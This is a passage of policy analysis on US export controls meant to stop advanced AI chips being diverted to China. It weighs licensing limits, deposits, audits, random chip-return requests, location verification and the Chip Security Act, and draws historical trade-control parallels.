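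The November rule leaves much of that interpretation in place and controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Reporters traced about four times as many servers to companies in China linked to Alice Huang.

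The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Johor opens with only Malaysian customers and takes on a large Chinese one two years later. Its operator must then get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster explains. A foreign server maker also cannot escape the control by showing that American parts make up only a small share of the server's value. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The exemption for recommender systems applies only if the required reports are in order.

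In 1915 Britain addressed a similar problem by making the Netherlands Overseas Trust's guarantee against re-export cover products made from imported goods as well as the goods themselves. Otherwise, a Dutch factory could have sold Germany copper wire without breaking its promise not to re-export copper.

The limit applies to how much computing a customer can use at one time, and a patient customer can still do a lot with less. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the total:

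computation = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips.

An H200 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If 760 of them run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate a customer would need a little over six months to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

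A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of five providers. The rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one, but five unconnected providers would each be below the limit. Training a large model this way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model would work well, since each site can answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training more than everyday use.

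Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could check how much computing each customer has used by comparing billing records with logs of which machines it occupied. Cloud companies would report these totals twice a year, and they would have to share information to catch a customer that spread its work among them. This is quite intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit it to large customers. It also does little to identify a Chinese company that rents through a front company elsewhere.

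EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reported that BIS did not quantify the computing involved. The cost of the rule to foreign data centres and Chinese AI companies is therefore hard to estimate. Renting chips in Malaysia was a lawful alternative to smuggling them, and a Chinese company that loses it may be willing to pay more for a diverted server. The counter-argument is that rented computing gave Chinese companies the same benefit as smuggled chips, so continuing to allow it would have largely defeated the purpose of the controls on shipments.

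### Trusted consignees

Licensing every shipment is slow, so BIS can instead examine buyers once, in advance, and let those it finds reliable receive controlled chips without a separate licence each time. In 2024 it extended this "validated end user" scheme to data centres. In return, the operator of an approved data centre must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which gives inspectors the list of servers they often lack elsewhere.

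The scheme's closest precedent is the Netherlands Overseas Trust, which also spared honest importers a separate inquiry into every cargo. The scheme's weakness is that one bad approval can cover thousands of chips. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider even though the company lacked experience. BIS would presumably vet applicants more carefully than Nvidia did, but it would be judging the same kind of young, fast-growing company.

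The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke a company's trusted status. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appeared alongside a rule that removed participants from the wider programme. Losing the status is a serious punishment for a company that plans to keep buying chips, but not for one set up to make a single large purchase and disappear.

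The Dutch Trust dealt with this problem by requiring importers to put down a deposit. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 servers at $550,000 each and secretly sells 100 of them to China. At April 2026 prices, and with handling costs of $50,000 a server, it gains about $40 million. A deposit of 20% of the purchase price would put $110 million at risk, so the sale would pay only if the chance of losing the deposit were below 36%. The maximum civil penalty gives the same threshold, but with a deposit BIS would already hold the money. If the company diverted all 1,000 servers, however, it would gain $400 million and still profit after losing the deposit. Deposits therefore work better against a real business that diverts a few servers than against a front company.

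### Checking customers and auditing the checks

Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways the United States could start verifying chip exports within about a year. They rated each method by how hard it would be for smugglers, front companies and state-backed buyers to evade.

| Method | What the checker does | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing paperwork | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records | Low | Documents can be false |
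| Comparing use with business | Asks whether the customer's trade fits its stated use of the chips | Low | A front company can invent a suitable business |
| Deeper customer checks | Finds out who owns and runs the buyer | Medium | Company databases have gaps |
| Audits of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | Exporters may fail to report large customers |
| Live video | Watches staff or fixed cameras show the servers | Medium | Owners can stage or fake the scene |
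| Site inspection | Visits and examines the servers | High | Expensive, and replicas can fool a careless inspector |
| Random return request | Asks the owner to send in a particular chip | High | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
| Location verification | Times a chip's replies to servers at known places | High | Works only when the chip is running and online |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, not the results of tests. Their "high" rating for site inspections looks generous given the alleged use of replicas at Company-1, although they do advise inspectors to check that the machines work, look for tampered labels and confirm the identity of everyone who shows them round.

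Customer checks are the cheapest remedy to start with. Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also establish who ultimately owns the buyer, who runs it and where it will install the chips. Software would then compare those names with American blacklists and public company filings. In Megaspeed's case, that search could have shown that the owner was a newly registered company.

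These checks happen before the sale, so they miss a buyer who turns dishonest later. Britain's navicert system had the same limit, because officials could do little about what an apparently honest Danish merchant did after the cargo arrived.

BIS could not review all this by itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, which it doesn't do yet. In the Super Micro case, a manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so it would be safer for BIS to assign auditors than to let exporters pick them.

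Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for auditing chip buyers. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. An auditor who inspects only the data centres that a chip buyer has declared could likewise miss servers that were sent elsewhere.

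### Asking for a chip back

BIS could ask owners to send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. Officials would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. If an owner missed the deadline or sent a fake, BIS would investigate.

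This would disturb a data centre very little. As with a sample of servers, 20 random requests would have about an 88% chance of exposing a site where a tenth of the chips were missing. At a site with 2,107 servers of eight chips each, 20 chips are 0.12% of the total, about a quarter of the number technicians might replace in a year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare.

The method would have been especially useful against a warehouse full of replicas, because the owner would have had to present a working chip with the right identity. It can also cover real chips that are still in boxes. Embassies would bear most of the cost, since they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

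The deadline is also weakest in those countries. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to get a chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use a major courier, whose records should show where the parcel started, but a smuggler could still bring the chip to Malaysia before shipping it. Repeated requests would still make diversion expensive and risky, because the smuggler would need a buyer in China who was willing to remove chips from working servers at a day's notice.

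A complete register would be difficult to build, because BIS would need foreign governments and resellers to report later sales. None of the earlier controls closely resembles this method. In 1915, for example, nobody could have identified a particular barrel of lard and asked a Danish merchant to return it.

### Location verification

A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help to prove where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip answers with a unique cryptographic key. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds,

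maximum distance = 100 × *t* kilometres.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a slow connection. The test is therefore better at ruling out diversion than at proving it.

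Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The top of that annual range is about the price of 40 servers in the Keelung case. They warn that an owner might falsify the timing or an attacker might take over a landmark server. More landmark servers near risky countries, and a register that ties each chip to an address, would make this harder.

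The larger problem is that the method cannot detect chips in transit or storage. Company-1's servers allegedly went straight from a repacking firm to China, so they might never have gone online in Southeast Asia. A missing reply is still useful if officials know how many chips a site should have. If a Malaysian data centre received 5,000 chips in January and only 3,000 had replied by December, BIS would know where to send an inspector. But chips in a data centre still waiting for electricity would not reply either.

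CoCom's delivery verification had a similar purpose, but it confirmed only that a machine had arrived, whereas a location check can be repeated daily for as long as the chip is in use.

Nvidia already has some of the technology needed to track chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The tool is optional, so it may help an honest company find a stolen server, but an owner who plans to divert one can leave it off.

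### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon take that choice away from customers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

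Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), so the Act was close to becoming law on 8 December.

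The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose location verification by timing signals, but it could also choose site inspections or statements from the company itself. If the final law leaves the same choice, its value will depend heavily on which method the department picks, because a dishonest owner can sign a false statement as easily as a false lease.

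Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because the people who allegedly prepared replicas for the Commerce Department's inspection at Company-1 could not have done so if nobody had told them the date. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but notes that the department may act sooner.

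The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the evidence is one supporter's memory. But his account is consistent with Nvidia's own work on location software, and "infeasible" now looks like the weakest part of the industry's case. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has tried the method on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat.

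Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That would deal with the problem of silence, since an unlicensed chip in Shenzhen would be much less useful. It would also give the United States a say over whether a Malaysian or German data centre could run, so foreign customers might well buy fewer American chips.

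The defence bill would also require a licence rule for remote access, according to Chris McGuire. BIS has already issued such a rule, but a future administration would find a law harder to drop than a regulation such as the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Sending licensed chips through the United States

The January 2026 policy on the H200 allows some sales to China, but the chips must first pass through the United States, where they undergo testing and incur the 25% tariff. BIS requires the testing laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

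Medieval rulers did something similar with the staple right, which forced traders to take their goods through a particular town. Merchants chose Amsterdam's market because it was useful, but from 1259 traders passing Cologne on the Rhine had to stop and offer their goods to the townspeople for three days. American buyers have a comparable advantage now, because their orders take priority over sales to China.

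The English wool staple at Calais is a closer match for the tariff. From 1363 the Crown sent most wool exports through the town, where its officials could supervise and tax them. This raised revenue effectively, but the duty on raw wool was much heavier than the duty on cloth, which encouraged the English to weave their wool at home. Cloth eventually replaced wool as the country's main export. A charge on the lawful route can have a similar effect today if it gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose Chinese chips, although Beijing already wanted them to.

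Testing in the United States shows that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but not who uses them later. The policy would affect diversion mainly through prices. In April 2026 a smuggled B300 server cost about 80% more in China than its American list price, so legal sales with a 25% charge could take a lot of business from smugglers.

That would work only for chips that qualify, and the B300 does not. The licensed H200 trade was also too brief to show whether lawful sales reduce smuggling. Even if they do, China still gets computing power that the controls were meant to deny it.

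### Objections from the hubs and from opponents of controls

Companies in the hubs complain more about having to choose between the United States and China than about any one check. Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale of the consultancy APAC Advisors wrote that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to take part in both countries' technology industries. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects this to become "progressively harder". However, EconoTimes writes that the November rule appears to test particular shipments and uses, and does not require every Southeast Asian company to leave the Chinese market.

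That is right for most companies, but less reassuring for a data centre. If a large Chinese tenant takes it over the limit, the operator must get a licence or risk losing access to new chips. An American competitor in the same hub also needs a licence to serve that tenant, but it can buy chips for other customers without one. The hub governments can therefore reasonably complain that the rule favours American companies. A trusted-consignee scheme open to local companies on the same terms would address much of that complaint.

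The American law firm Morrison Foerster thinks BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier data centres with Chinese customers were lawful. Operators relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014, so it would be unfair to punish them for what BIS had told them was allowed. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the 12 million limit and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main issues.

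Beijing opposes the whole approach, and in July 2026 it denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection has some merit, because every licence and inspection slows trade. But checks on a few thousand expensive servers would have little effect on a hub's ordinary trade in food, clothes and machinery, unless Washington carried out its threat of wider import restrictions.

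Other critics point out that smugglers can get around all of these methods. Avellar and Grunewald agree but argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. Several weak checks can also add up. If three independent checks each catch 15% of diverted servers, the chance that at least one catches a given server is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. That is just above the 36% at which diversion would become unprofitable at April's prices, if BIS could collect the full penalty.

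The calculation works only if the checks are independent. Tracing paperwork, vetting the customer and auditing the exporter may all rely on the same sales manager's report, so one lie could defeat all three. Combining them with return requests and location verification is more valuable because that evidence comes from the chip itself, and a dishonest sales manager cannot produce the chip once it is in China.
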